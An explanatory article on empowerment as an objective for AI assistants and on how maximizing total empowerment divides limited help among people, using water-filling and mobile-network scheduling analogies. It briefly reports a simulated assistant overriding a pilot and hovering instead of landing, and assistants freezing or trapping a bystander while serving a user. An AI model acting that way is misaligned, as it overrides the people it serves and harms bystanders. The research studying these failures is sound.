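# Favoring people whose empowerment is cheapest for an AI to raise

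## What an empowerment-maximizing AI measures and maximizes

In artificial intelligence research, empowerment measures how much a person's actions can determine what happens next. Its unit is the bit, and each additional bit doubles the number of outcomes the person can reliably choose between. Since the 2010s, some researchers have proposed increasing empowerment as a goal for robots and AI assistants. The machine would expand what a person can bring about, instead of guessing what they want and delivering it.

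Nearly all of this research concerns one machine and one person. An AI that serves many people must also divide its limited time, computing power and money among them. If it maximizes their total empowerment, it will direct its help wherever measured control rises most per unit of help. That may favor people who already have skills and good equipment, while people whose control takes more help to raise get little or nothing. In other circumstances, it may favor the worst off. Which group it favors depends a good deal on what the measure counts.

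### Empowerment as channel capacity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in *Empowerment* (2005). They wanted a single quantity that any agent, animal or robot, could use to decide which situations to prefer. Sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and money in a person's bank account all seemed to them to give the agent more options. Counting the actions an agent can perform is a misleading measure of its options, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions.

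Their solution borrows from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines. Treat the person's actions as the message sent, and the later state of the world as the message received. The mutual information between the two is the number of bits that the received message carries, on average, about the one sent. It varies with how often the sender uses each possible message. Channel capacity is the highest value it can take, and empowerment is that capacity:

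E = max I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of actions, S is the state of the world after the sequence ends, I is mutual information, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on the available action sequences. In the 2005 version, S includes only what the agent's sensors register, so the measure excludes control that the agent cannot perceive. Much of the later work uses the state of the world itself.

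When actions work reliably, empowerment depends only on how many distinct outcomes a person can bring about. Someone who can bring about any one of 4 outcomes has 2 bits of empowerment, and someone with 8 has 3 bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) states the general rule that perfect control over N distinguishable states gives log₂ N bits, and no control gives zero. Unreliable actions lower the figure, so a person with two buttons, each of which produces the other's result one time in ten, has about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

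Empowerment measures what someone could do, regardless of what they then choose to do. Klyubin and colleagues summarize the maxim behind it as "keep your options open". *Empowerment: An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives the everyday example that most people would say it is better to own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open.

An agent's empowerment depends on its circumstances as well as its abilities. In one of the 2005 experiments, a simulated agent on a grid had a sensor with 16 possible readings, which showed the rough direction of a signal. Klyubin and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to find the best set of moves for each starting place. Near the source of the signal, the agent could produce all 16 readings within four moves, which gave it 4 bits of empowerment. Twenty cells away, with the same sensor and the same limits on its moves, it could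 produce only seven readings, or 2.807 bits.

### Why give an assistant this goal

Assistants are usually built to infer what the user wants and then help bring it about. Maximizing the user's empowerment instead appeals to people who think the inference is the least reliable step.

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) starts from Isaac Asimov's fictional rules for robots, which forbid harming humans and require obedience. To follow a rule against harm, a robot must understand what "harm" means, and human lawyers argue over what it covers. A robot can maximize a person's empowerment without understanding such words. In one of the paper's simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's path but does not affect the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximizes it moves there and lets the person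 pass. The robot does this without being programmed with information about lasers or the person's destination. Maximizing the person's empowerment also keeps the robot from crowding them, because a robot standing too close is an obstacle.

The robot still has to identify the human, know roughly what the human can do and perceive, and predict what follows. Salge and Polani also point to the time horizon as a critical limit, because a robot that looks only a few steps ahead will miss restrictions that take away some of a person's freedom now but protect much more of it later.

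Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, made the direct comparison with goal inference. A simulated person stood on a grid, trapped by blocks too heavy to move, and an assistant could move the blocks. One type of assistant watched the person and guessed at the goal. The other raised the person's empowerment, which the researchers estimated by sampling 1,000 possible futures and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. With the person walled in at the center of the grid, the results over 100 trials were:

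| Assistant | Reached the goal | Mean steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Raises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

When the assistants that guessed the person's goal were unsure or mistaken, they sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and nothing moved again. The empowering assistant had no guess to get wrong. It helped more slowly than an assistant with a good guess, but did much better than one with a bad guess.

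Du and colleagues then tested real users, who had to land a simulated spacecraft with an assistant sharing the controls. For speed, they replaced empowerment with a rougher proxy, the spread of states that random actions lead to. Users landed successfully more often with this help. The assistant's objective added a weighted empowerment term to the ordinary task score. When the weight was too high, the assistant overrode the pilot and hovered. Landing reduces a person's options, as does spending money or making any commitment, so an assistant that only adds options will sometimes stop people from doing what they wanted the options for.

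Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, compare a good assistant to a parent who equips a child to make decisions instead of prescribing the best outcome. Their version of empowerment, called effective empowerment, measures how much a person's actions influence the future given how that person actually behaves, without searching for the best possible mix of actions. It adds up this influence over time, with later moments counting for less. This design made it practical in larger settings, including the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. They also proved that if the assistant looks far enough ahead, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the reward a person can expect, averaged over many possible goals. The proof assumes that those goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen and that the person can eventually reach any state.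 Because the bound is an average, it gives no guarantee about a particular person's goal.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots and coding tools. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then spend time fixing one wrong assumption in it. Ellis and colleagues trained an assistant to write the predictable stretches and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred it to a strong alternative. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often, although it made 38% fewer of them, and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. The sample is small, but the measures consistently favor the trained assistant.

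### Power as the chance of reaching goals

Channel capacity contains no goals at all, and Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, regard that as a defect, because being able to attain goals is a large part of what people mean by power. They propose a different measure, goal-attainment power. It starts from a list of goals a person might have. A goal is simply a condition that the world could satisfy, and the AI does not try to work out which one the person holds. The calculation then has four steps:

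1. For each goal on the list, estimate the chance that the person would reach it if they pursued it. Multiply by a discount factor below 1 for every step of delay. A goal that already holds scores 1, and an impossible one scores 0.
2. Raise each of these numbers to a power ζ (zeta) that is greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2.
3. Add up the results over all the goals.
4. Take the logarithm to base 2, which gives a figure in bits.

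In symbols, with C(g) for the discounted chance of reaching goal g:

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

Suppose the list has four goals for a person sitting in a room, and the discount factor is 0.9. Staying in the room scores 1. Getting into the garden, which takes one step and always works, scores 0.9. Catching a bus, which also takes one step but works only half the time, scores 0.45. Getting onto the roof is impossible and scores 0. The squares are 1, 0.81, 0.2025 and 0, which sum to 2.0125, so the person has about 1 bit of power. Because the scores are squared, the bus adds a quarter as much to the sum as the garden, although it is half as likely to work.

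Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes seems more powerful than someone who can choose between two coin tosses. The exponent is there to reflect this difference, since the formula would score the two people the same with an exponent of 1. The logarithm makes the power from two unconnected sets of choices add up. It also means that a person who can attain any of k goals for certain and without delay has log₂ k bits, just as under channel capacity.

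Elsewhere the two measures separate, sometimes violently. The table below uses an exponent of 2 and leaves delay aside.

| What the person can do | Channel capacity | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between 4 certain outcomes, each a possible goal | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Choose between 2 coin tosses, with 4 different results | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Flip switches that affect no goal | 9 bits | none |
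| Reach any of 4 goals with an assistant's help | 3.70 bits | 2 bits |

The last two rows come from Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. Over three time steps, a robot can either make a board of seven switches respond to a person or help the person reach one of four possible goals. The switches have nothing to do with those goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits. With the robot's help, the person can instead reach one of the four goals at the first, second or third step, or never reach one, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximizes channel capacity chooses the board because it scores more than 5 bits higher, and adding switches or time steps widens that margin without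 limit.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues built that case to make a point, so they also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each. They ranked the states by channel capacity and by a score that rises with goal-attainment power. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. These environments contained no goal-irrelevant switches, which should have helped the two measures agree. An AI's choice of measure can therefore change what help it gives, even when it is helping only one person.

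Goal-attainment power also has weaknesses. Someone has to list the goals and model how people pursue them, including their mistakes. Heitzig and Potham warn that convenient but inaccurate goal lists and models could lead to wishful thinking, and they call for independent attempts to break the whole approach. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that either measure is a safe objective by itself.

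### From one person to many

Every experiment described so far had one person to help at a time. Salge and Polani said they had not considered true multi-agent empowerment, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' mathematical model of a robot also includes only one human. The main exception is Heitzig and Potham's formula, which combines many people's power and gives extra weight to those who have little.

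When an AI is helping one person and the results of its actions are certain, it only has to rank those actions, so the scale of the measure hardly matters. Counting the outcomes open to the person gives the same ranking as taking the logarithm of that count. With two people, the scale can change whom the AI helps. Suppose the AI can either take Ana from 2 reliable outcomes to 4, or take Ben from 64 to 96. An AI that adds up outcomes helps Ben, because he would gain 32 and Ana would gain 2. An AI that adds up bits (base-2 logarithms of the counts) helps Ana, because she would gain 1 bit and Ben would gain about 0.58.

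The simplest goal for an AI with many users is an additive objective, which sums everyone's empowerment with equal weights. The AI has a limited budget of help, which may consist of time, computing power, money or attention. Each person's conversion rate is how much their measured control rises per unit of help, and it may change as they receive more. Adding bits across people assumes that one person's bit is comparable to another's, which is disputed. Salge and colleagues accept such comparisons in principle, even between different organisms. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) made comparability a design aim for the goal-reaching chances that underlie their measure. If the AI assumes that bits are comparable and allocates its budget to maximize the sum, who gets the help?

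## How a limited budget of help is divided when total empowerment is the goal

Suppose an AI can spend an hour helping either of two people. If its goal is to maximize the sum of their empowerment, measured in bits, it compares how many bits the hour would add for each person and helps whoever would gain more. It then makes the same comparison for the next hour. How much power either person already has matters only if it affects how much they would gain.

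This marginal-gain rule follows from a swap argument. If one person's last minute of help adds less than an extra minute would add for somebody else, moving that minute raises total empowerment. In the best plan, where no such swap remains, everyone who gets help gains equally from their last minute, and the people who get none would gain no more than that from their first.

If person i has bᵢ(mᵢ) bits after mᵢ hours of help, and the AI has M hours altogether, the problem is:

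maximize b₁(m₁) + b₂(m₂) + … subject to m₁ + m₂ + … = M

The swap argument leads to the best plan as long as each extra hour of help adds no more to a person's empowerment than the hour before it. Who gets the help then depends on how quickly each person gains bits of empowerment and how soon those gains start to shrink.

### If every hour adds the same number of bits

In the simplest case, each hour of help raises a person's empowerment by a fixed amount. Suppose an AI has ten hours to give, and one person gains 0.5 bits of empowerment per hour while another gains 0.4. Giving all ten hours to the first person adds 5 bits, splitting them evenly adds 4.5, and giving them all to the second adds 4. An AI that maximizes total empowerment therefore gives the first person all ten hours, even though that person gains only 25% more per hour.

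An advantage of a thousandth of a bit would have had the same effect, because the calculation doesn't scale the help to the size of the advantage. Even with a budget of ten thousand hours, the person who gains more slowly still gets none. If there are a million people to help, one of them gets all the hours.

Constant gains in bits are a strong assumption, though. A person who gains one bit an hour doubles their options every hour, and has about a thousand times as many after ten hours. Some help does work like this for a while. For example, a tool that someone can use or not, whatever else they are doing, may double the number of outcomes they can choose between. But much help only adds a few options to the ones already there.

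### If every hour adds the same number of options

Let k be the number of options a person has now, a the number they gain from each hour of help, and m the hours they receive. Then

bits = log₂(k + a·m)

Each hour adds the same number of options, but a shrinking number of bits, because ten new options matter less to someone with a thousand than to someone with ten. After m hours, the rate at which further help adds bits is

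a / ((k + a·m) · ln 2) = 1.44 / (k/a + m)

The person's options and their rate of gain appear in this expression only as the ratio k/a, which is the number of hours the AI must work to double the person's options, and so to give them their first additional bit. The AI therefore starts with the person who has the lowest k/a. It helps only them until their k/a + m reaches the next person's k/a, then divides its time equally between the two, and adds each further person in the same way.

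For example, Person A has 16 options and gains 16 more from each hour of help, so k/a is 1. Person B has 4 options and gains 1 more per hour, so k/a is 4. The table shows how many bits each successive hour would add.

| Hour of help | Added for A | Added for B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Second | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Third | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Fourth | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Fifth | 0.26 | 0.17 |

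If the AI has 3 hours of help to give, it gives them all to A, because each adds more than B's first hour would. A ends up with 64 options, or 6 bits, while B stays at 2 bits. A's gains shrink with additional help, so A's fourth hour adds the same amount as B's first, and A's fifth the same as B's second. With 7 hours, the AI therefore gives 5 to A and 2 to B.

| Budget | Hours for A | Hours for B | A's options | B's options | A's bits | B's bits |
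|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 hours | 3 | 0 | 64 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 hours | 5 | 2 | 96 | 6 | 6.58 | 2.58 |
| 103 hours | 53 | 50 | 864 | 54 | 9.75 | 5.75 |

B's exclusion ends once the budget is large enough, unlike in the case of constant gains in bits. As the budget grows further, the two people get nearly the same number of hours. But the gap in their empowerment, which was 2 bits before the AI arrived, grows to 4 bits and then stays there however much help the AI has to give. This is because a person's number of options, k + a·m, equals a × (k/a + m), and the AI keeps k/a + m equal for everyone it is helping. Their options therefore end up in proportion to what each gains per hour, a ratio of 16 to 1 for A and B.

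An AI that maximizes the total chooses this arrangement over an even split to gain less than a tenth of a bit. If it split the 7 hours evenly, the two people would have 9.08 bits between them instead of 9.17. B would have about a third of a bit more, and A about four tenths of a bit less.

### Who comes first

Suppose B instead has only 2 options but gains 4 from each hour of help. B is worse off than before, but B's k/a falls from 4 to 0.5, below A's. The AI now gives B the first half hour alone, then splits the remaining time equally between A and B. With 3 hours in total, B gets 1.75 hours and A gets 1.25, and the gap in their empowerment narrows from 3 bits to 2.

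Raising a person's empowerment takes less help when they have fewer options and when they gain more options per hour. A better-off person therefore goes first only if their proportional lead in options gained per hour is larger than their proportional lead in options already held. In the original example, A had 4 times B's options but gained 16 times as many per hour, so A went first. In the revised example, A has 8 times B's options but gains only 4 times as many per hour, so B goes first.

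If everyone gained options at the same pace, an AI that maximized total empowerment in bits would divide its help like an egalitarian. It would help the person with the fewest options until they caught up with the next, then help those two together, and so on, helping the best-off person only once everyone else had caught up. If everyone started with the same number of options, it would favor whoever gained them fastest.

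Such an AI therefore need not favor people who are already powerful, but diminishing returns may not protect the worst off either. A little help goes a long way for someone who has almost nothing, but this accounts only for differences in k, and people also differ in a. The circumstances that leave someone with few options, such as poor equipment or illness, may also reduce what they gain from an hour of help. Whether they usually do, and by how much, is an empirical question whose answer cannot be determined from the formula.

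The order also depends on whether one hour of help can reach several people. Suppose four people are in the original B's position, and the AI can teach them together as effectively as it could teach one. The first hour then adds about 0.32 bits for each person, or 1.29 bits in total, which is more than the 1 bit that A's first hour adds. The AI would therefore help the group before A, even though it would leave these four people until last if it had to help them one by one.

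This arithmetic works for Heitzig and Potham's measure of goal-attainment power as well as for channel capacity, because their measure is also the logarithm of a sum. Here k is the current sum of the goal scores, and a is how much an hour of help adds to it.

### Pouring water over an uneven floor

Communication engineers have long had a name for this way of dividing a budget: water-filling. Their version concerns a transmitter that has a fixed amount of power to spread over several channels, some noisier than others. A channel with power P and noise N carries ½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits per use, so each extra unit of power adds less than the last. The transmitter carries the most information in total if it gives each channel

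P = ν − N, or nothing if N is greater than ν

where ν is a common level, chosen so that the power adds up to the budget. One can picture a tank with an uneven floor, whose height at each channel is that channel's noise. Water poured into the tank collects first in the deepest part and then spreads as the surface rises. The depth of the water over each channel is the power it gets, and the highest parts of the floor stay dry.

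When an AI divides its time, the water is hours of help and the height of the floor under each person is k/a. In the example of A and B, the floor is 1 under A and 4 under B. Three hours of help raise the water to 4, the height of the floor under B, and seven hours raise it to 6.

Xie, in *Lecture 19*, part of a university course on information theory, introduces the method through Christmas shopping, which is closer to the AI's problem than radio is. A shopper with a fixed budget wants many gifts but also some variety, so the benefit of spending w on an item with unit price p is log(1 + w/p). The best plan starts with the cheapest item and moves on to dearer ones only as the benefit of buying more of the same falls. Replacing the price with k/a gives the AI's problem exactly, because

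log₂(k + a·m) = log₂ k + log₂(1 + m/(k/a))

and no amount of help changes the first term. The price of a gift corresponds to the hours that a person's first additional bit takes. Xie ends with a blunt summary of what happens to channels at the high end of the scale: "very noisy channels are abandoned".

*Water Filling in Communications*, by Gowers, Hill and colleagues, gives an example in which three channels with floors of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 share one unit of power. The best shares are 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133. If the unit is one hour of an AI's time, three people who differ only moderately get 32, 20 and 8 minutes. A fourth person with a floor of 1.4 would get nothing, because the water level is about 1.33. TU Berlin's *References & Further Reading* cites the standard graduate textbook, Cover and Thomas's *Elements of Information Theory* (2006), for a full proof of the rule.

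The resemblance is expected because empowerment was defined as a channel capacity, but it has limits. Unlike a channel without power, which carries nothing, a person without help keeps the options they already had. More important, all the channels in the engineering problem serve the same transmitter, so cutting power to a noisy one just sends the message by another route, and nobody loses anything. If each channel stands for a different person, cutting one off means that person gets no help.

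### Mobile networks and distant users

Mobile phone networks have the same problem. A base station serves some phones that are close to it and others at the edge of its range. Caire, Müller and Knopp (2007) explain in *Hard Fairness Versus Proportional Fairness in Wireless Communications* that the network carries the most data if, at every moment, only the phone with the best channel transmits. Since signals weaken with distance, that policy would give nearly all the airtime to people close to the base station, and distant users "would starve".

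The policy is harmless if the differences between users are temporary. *Multiuser capacity and opportunistic communication*, a chapter of Tse and Viswanath's textbook on wireless communication, considers phones whose signals all rise and fall around the same average. Each phone is then the strongest some of the time, and serving the strongest one at each moment maximizes both the total speed and each user's average speed. Phones are starved of service when the differences last, for example because some are farther from the base station. Similarly, an AI that always helps whoever gains most should spread its help around if everyone is sometimes easy to help and sometimes hard, but not if some people are always harder to help than others.

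*Efficiency and Fairness Trade-Offs in SC-FDMA Schedulers* (Davaslioglu and Ayanoglu, 2014) measures the effect in a simulated network of 57 antenna sectors, comparing several ways of dividing the radio spectrum among the phones in each. With 8 users per sector, the method that maximized total speed left 9% of users with nothing. A user at the 10th percentile got 0.53 megabits per second, and the median user got 2.64.

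They compared this with proportional fair scheduling, which third-generation networks had already adopted for data. The scheduler divides the speed each phone could get now by its recent average speed, and serves the phone with the highest ratio. A distant phone thus gets its turn when its signal is better than usual. In the simulation, speeds rose to 2.17 megabits at the 10th percentile and 4.13 at the median, while users above roughly the 70th percentile got less than before. Total speed fell by less than a fifth.

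Davaslioglu and Ayanoglu also found that the method that maximized total speed produced less equal speeds as more users joined. The index of equality they used is 1 when everyone has the same speed and 1 divided by the number of users when one person has it all. It fell to 0.34 with 16 users. When more people compete for each slice of spectrum, it is more likely that somebody close by can make better use of it. An AI with millions of users would presumably find such a person nearly every time.

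Still, only 9% of the simulated users got nothing, whereas a strictly linear problem would have given everything to one user. This is probably partly because signal strength also varied across the spectrum, so different users were the best choice for different parts of it. Similarly, an AI that can offer many kinds of help should concentrate it less than an AI that can offer only one, if different people are best at using different kinds.

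Over a long period, a proportionally fair scheduler maximizes the sum of the logarithms of users' speeds. Bits are already logarithms of options, so an AI that adds up bits applies the same formula to options. Yet the scheduler serves everyone, while the AI with 3 hours gives B nothing. A phone without airtime has a speed of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no plan that leaves a phone out can be the best. Person B has 4 options without any help, so the best plan can leave B out, because doing so forgoes only the modest gain that B would have made.

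### When later hours add more than earlier ones

Some help does little until there is enough of it. Half a course of medical treatment or driving lessons may be worth much less than half as much as the full course. Suppose that m hours of help give a person m² bits of empowerment, so that the first hour adds 1 bit, the second 3 and the third 5. If an AI has 4 hours to divide between two identical people, an even split gives them 4 bits each, or 8 in total. Giving all 4 hours to one person produces 16 bits, but the other person gets nothing.

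In this case the even split is the worst possible division. It equalizes what each person would gain from the next minute, which identified the best plan when gains were shrinking. When gains are growing, the same condition identifies the lowest total, and moving time toward either person raises it. An AI that decided hour by hour would give all the time to one person, as would one that planned ahead, because after the first hour goes to either person, the next hour adds 3 bits for that person and only 1 for the other. Since the two people are identical, which of them gets everything may depend on who asked first.

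Channel capacity gives a result very like the m² formula whenever help makes unreliable actions more reliable, so the formula is less artificial than it looks. Suppose a person has two buttons that are useless at first because each produces the other's result half the time. Each hour of help lowers that error rate by ten percentage points.

| Hours of help | Error rate | Empowerment in bits | Added by the last hour |
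|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | – |
| 1 | 40% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0% | 1 | 0.47 |

The fifth hour adds about sixteen times as much as the first, and near the start the bits grow almost exactly with the square of the hours. If two people have such buttons and the AI has 5 hours, fixing one person's buttons completely gives a total of 1 bit, while bringing both people's error rates down to 25% gives 0.38, so the AI fixes one person's buttons. If one person's buttons already work somewhat better, the AI repairs those first, since each hour there adds more. Diminishing returns favored people with few options, but they don't protect people whose actions hardly work at all.

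Increasing returns can also mean that a larger budget leaves someone with less help. Suppose person C gains 2 bits from every hour of help, while person D gains m² bits from m hours. With a budget of 1 hour, the AI helps C, who would gain 2 bits, rather than D, who would gain only 1. With 3 hours, it gives all of them to D, who gains 9 bits where C would have gained 6, so C no longer gets any help.

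Economists call the property that fails here resource monotonicity, which means that nobody ends up worse off when there is more to share. The additive objective has this property if everyone's returns diminish. In the picture of the tank, adding water raises the surface everywhere, so no one's share shrinks. With increasing returns the property can fail, and the person who loses out then has good reason to oppose a larger budget. An AI service's budget may change often, as computing becomes cheaper or an operator adds capacity, and an improvement in the service could end someone's help altogether.

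### An assistant with a user and a bystander

So far, the AI has been able to divide its help as it likes, but in a shared space a single action may help one person and get in another's way. To study this, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, built a set of simulated environments called Disempower-Grid. Each is a small grid with walls and movable boxes, containing an assistant, a user it is meant to help, and a bystander. The user and the bystander each head for a goal square. When either reaches their goal, they score a point and a new goal appears elsewhere.

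Yang and colleagues trained assistants either to raise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with that. They used effective empowerment, the version that depends on how people actually behave, and looked three steps ahead. The bystander's empowerment played no part in the training. Afterwards, the researchers called the bystander disempowered if they had less empowerment than they would have had with an assistant that acted at random. They did this in 100 randomly generated layouts for each of four sets of abilities.

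| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered when assistant raised user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered when assistant inferred user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two kinds of assistant did not differ significantly when they could move only adjacent boxes. When they could do more, their objective made a large difference. Assistants that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever it came near the user, probably because the bystander's movements interfered with what they were trying to predict. Assistants that raised empowerment had less to gain from freezing the bystander, since they already calculated empowerment as if the bystander moved at random.

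The paper also proves a theorem about when this harm occurs. A tradeoff is an action that raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's. The bystander loses overall if the assistant chooses tradeoffs often enough that the total loss exceeds the bystander's gains from the assistant's other actions. This is little more than adding up gains and losses, but it shows that the harm depends on the assistant's choices as well as on the layout.

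In one layout, the assistant harmed the bystander by leaving them trapped. The bystander started in a corner, shut in by a box. The assistant could move any box on the grid, but it learned to leave that one in place because the user's goal never appeared at the bystander's location, and freeing the bystander therefore never helped the user. The loss was worse with the assistant that inferred goals, which had no reason to consider the corner, whereas the user's empowerment at least includes that part of the grid. The comparison with a random assistant matters here because an assistant that moves boxes at random will eventually free the bystander by accident.

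The obvious remedy is to count the bystander's empowerment as well. In a preliminary experiment, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize the total of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, weighted equally. They used 110 layouts in which a person had to pick up a key before a goal would count. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Switching to the total increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference to it in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander reached more goals and the user reached significantly fewer.

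In one layout that the paper describes in more detail, the joint assistant stopped disempowering the bystander, but the user's empowerment and score both fell well below what an assistant devoted to the user had achieved. Both people still did much better than with a random assistant.

Yang and colleagues write that there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize" when choosing the weights. They suggest that an assistant that accepts a lower score for its user may in some sense fit society's values better, but they leave a principled treatment to later work. They also doubt that the method would scale to many bystanders, because the assistant would need to know what each of them can do.

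The experiment gives fair support to the view that including someone in the sum can redirect help toward them and leave the person who had it before materially worse off. It also suggests that inclusion does not guarantee help, since nearly half the bystanders saw no significant improvement. In those layouts, a step spent helping the user may have added more bits, which would fit the marginal-gain rule, or the training may have failed to find a better policy. It is hard to tell which, because the published results do not report what each step would have added for each person.

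Neither the joint-empowerment experiment nor the case of the trapped bystander tests what happens when people have different conversion rates. The trapped bystander went without help because the assistant's objective gave that person no weight, whereas person B had the same weight as A and still had to wait. In the joint experiment, the two simulated people moved around the same grid in the same way, and the researchers did not vary how much control each would gain from a given amount of help. A direct test would have to vary this, for instance by letting one person cross a cleared square in one step while the other needed four, and record whose path the assistant cleared first.

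## Why the same help raises measured control more for some people than for others

That an hour of help gave A 16 new options and B only one was an assumption of the example. Real differences may come from a person's body or circumstances, from how developers built the AI, or only from gaps in what the AI records. The cause matters because someone who gains little from one kind of help may gain more than anyone else from another.

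### Errors in acting

Take a two-way switch, and let e be the chance that a person who wants one position gets the other. The channel capacity is

1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

H(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, that the errors leave about the outcome. Someone with steady hands who errs 1% of the time has 0.92 bits of empowerment, while someone whose tremor sends 20% of attempts the wrong way has 0.28 bits.

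An AI could give either person an interface that removes the errors, perhaps by ignoring brief accidental touches. Or it could give them a second switch that controls something else.

| Help | Bits added at 1% error | Bits added at 20% error |
|---|---|---|
| An interface that removes the errors | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| A second switch, with the same error rate | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Both | 1.08 | 1.72 |

Removing the errors adds about nine times as much measured control for the person with the tremor as for the person with steady hands, while a second switch adds about three times as much for the person with steady hands. An AI that can only give people more things to control will therefore serve people with tremors last. If it can also steady their controls, it may serve them first, provided that steadying doesn't take many more resources than adding a switch. Removing errors also adds more for people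 who already have a lot to control. With ten switches, it would add 7.2 bits for the person with the tremor.

### Errors in choosing

People also make mistakes before they act, by picking the wrong option. In a common model of this, called Boltzmann rationality, people pick better options more often but sometimes pick any of the others. Heitzig and Potham use it to work out how many options an AI should offer. Suppose a menu has k options, each leading to a different goal, and the person wants one of them. The chance that they pick it is

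e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where β (beta) measures how reliably they choose. At β = 0 they pick at random, and as β rises their mistakes disappear. In goal-attainment power, this chance counts once for each of the k goals, raised to the exponent ζ:

power = log₂ k + ζ · log₂(e^β / (e^β + k − 1))

A longer menu raises the first term but lowers the second, because each new option is another way to make a mistake. The two effects balance when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With ζ = 2, someone with β = 2 gets the most bits, about 1.1, from a menu of about 6 options. Someone with β = 5 gets the most, 5.2 bits, from a menu of about 147 options.

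| Options on the menu | Right choice, β = 2 | Power, β = 2 | Right choice, β = 5 | Power, β = 5 | Channel capacity, either person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 | 99% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 | 97% | 2.49 | 2.58 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 | 89% | 3.97 | 4.32 |
| 147 | 5% | −1.55 | 50% | 5.22 | 7.20 |

(Power falls below zero when the squared chances add up to less than 1. Heitzig and Potham's full measure prevents this by always including a goal that already holds.)

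Channel capacity is the same for both people because it is a maximum over all the ways of choosing actions, so it describes someone who would use every option perfectly. It accounts for the tremor, which comes between the action and its result, but not for a bad choice, which comes before the action.

An AI that maximizes total channel capacity values options for an error-prone person as highly as for anyone else, but it may give 147 options to someone who would then pick the right one only 5% of the time. If it maximizes total goal-attainment power instead, it gives that person no more than six options, because more would only do harm. It then spends any further effort on adding options for people who choose more reliably.

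Help that prevents mistakes has the opposite effect under goal-attainment power, adding more for people who make more mistakes. On a six-option menu, clearer labels that raised β by 1 would add 0.85 bits for a person at β = 2 but only 0.06 for a person at β = 5. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a robot that asks for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and each step of delay brings a 1% loss, the robot does best to ask once before acting, which by their formula raises the person's power from 0.67 to 0.89 bits. For someone who errs 1% of the time, asking wastes a step, and a robot that maximizes channel capacity has no reason to ask either person.

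All of this depends on the AI's estimate of β. If it mistakes a person at β = 5 for one at β = 2, that person gets six options and 2.5 bits instead of 5.2. The opposite mistake loses about as many bits. Underestimates may be hard to correct, because this kind of AI doesn't try to learn what people want, so it can't easily tell an unusual choice from a wrong one. People with uncommon tastes might therefore get the short menus meant for people who make many mistakes.

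### Money, devices, literacy and time

An AI's help is often only one of several things a person needs. Suppose an AI can book clinic appointments online, and a choice among 16 appointments counts as 4 bits of control. To use this help, a person needs a phone, an internet connection, a bank card and the ability to read the confirmation. Someone with all of these gains 4 bits from a minute of help, while someone who lacks only the card gains nothing until the AI has helped them get one, and then gains all 4 bits at once.

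A person who lacks all four gains nothing toward an appointment until the last one is supplied. If each takes an hour to supply, this person gains an average of 1 bit per hour, compared with 4 for the person who lacks only a card. An AI that decides hour by hour would never start helping, because the first hour adds nothing. In practice, teaching someone to read takes far more than an hour. This is another case of increasing returns, and it favors people who are nearly equipped over people who lack almost everything. The effect is weaker for things with many uses, such as a phone, which adds options even without the other three.

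Other resources affect how much a person gains from the same help. A list of 40 job openings gives more options to someone with a car than to someone who depends on a bus. A parent with two free hours a week can take few of the courses an AI finds, and a well-drafted letter achieves more if the sender knows somebody who will read it. In Amartya Sen's capability approach, conditions like these are called conversion factors.

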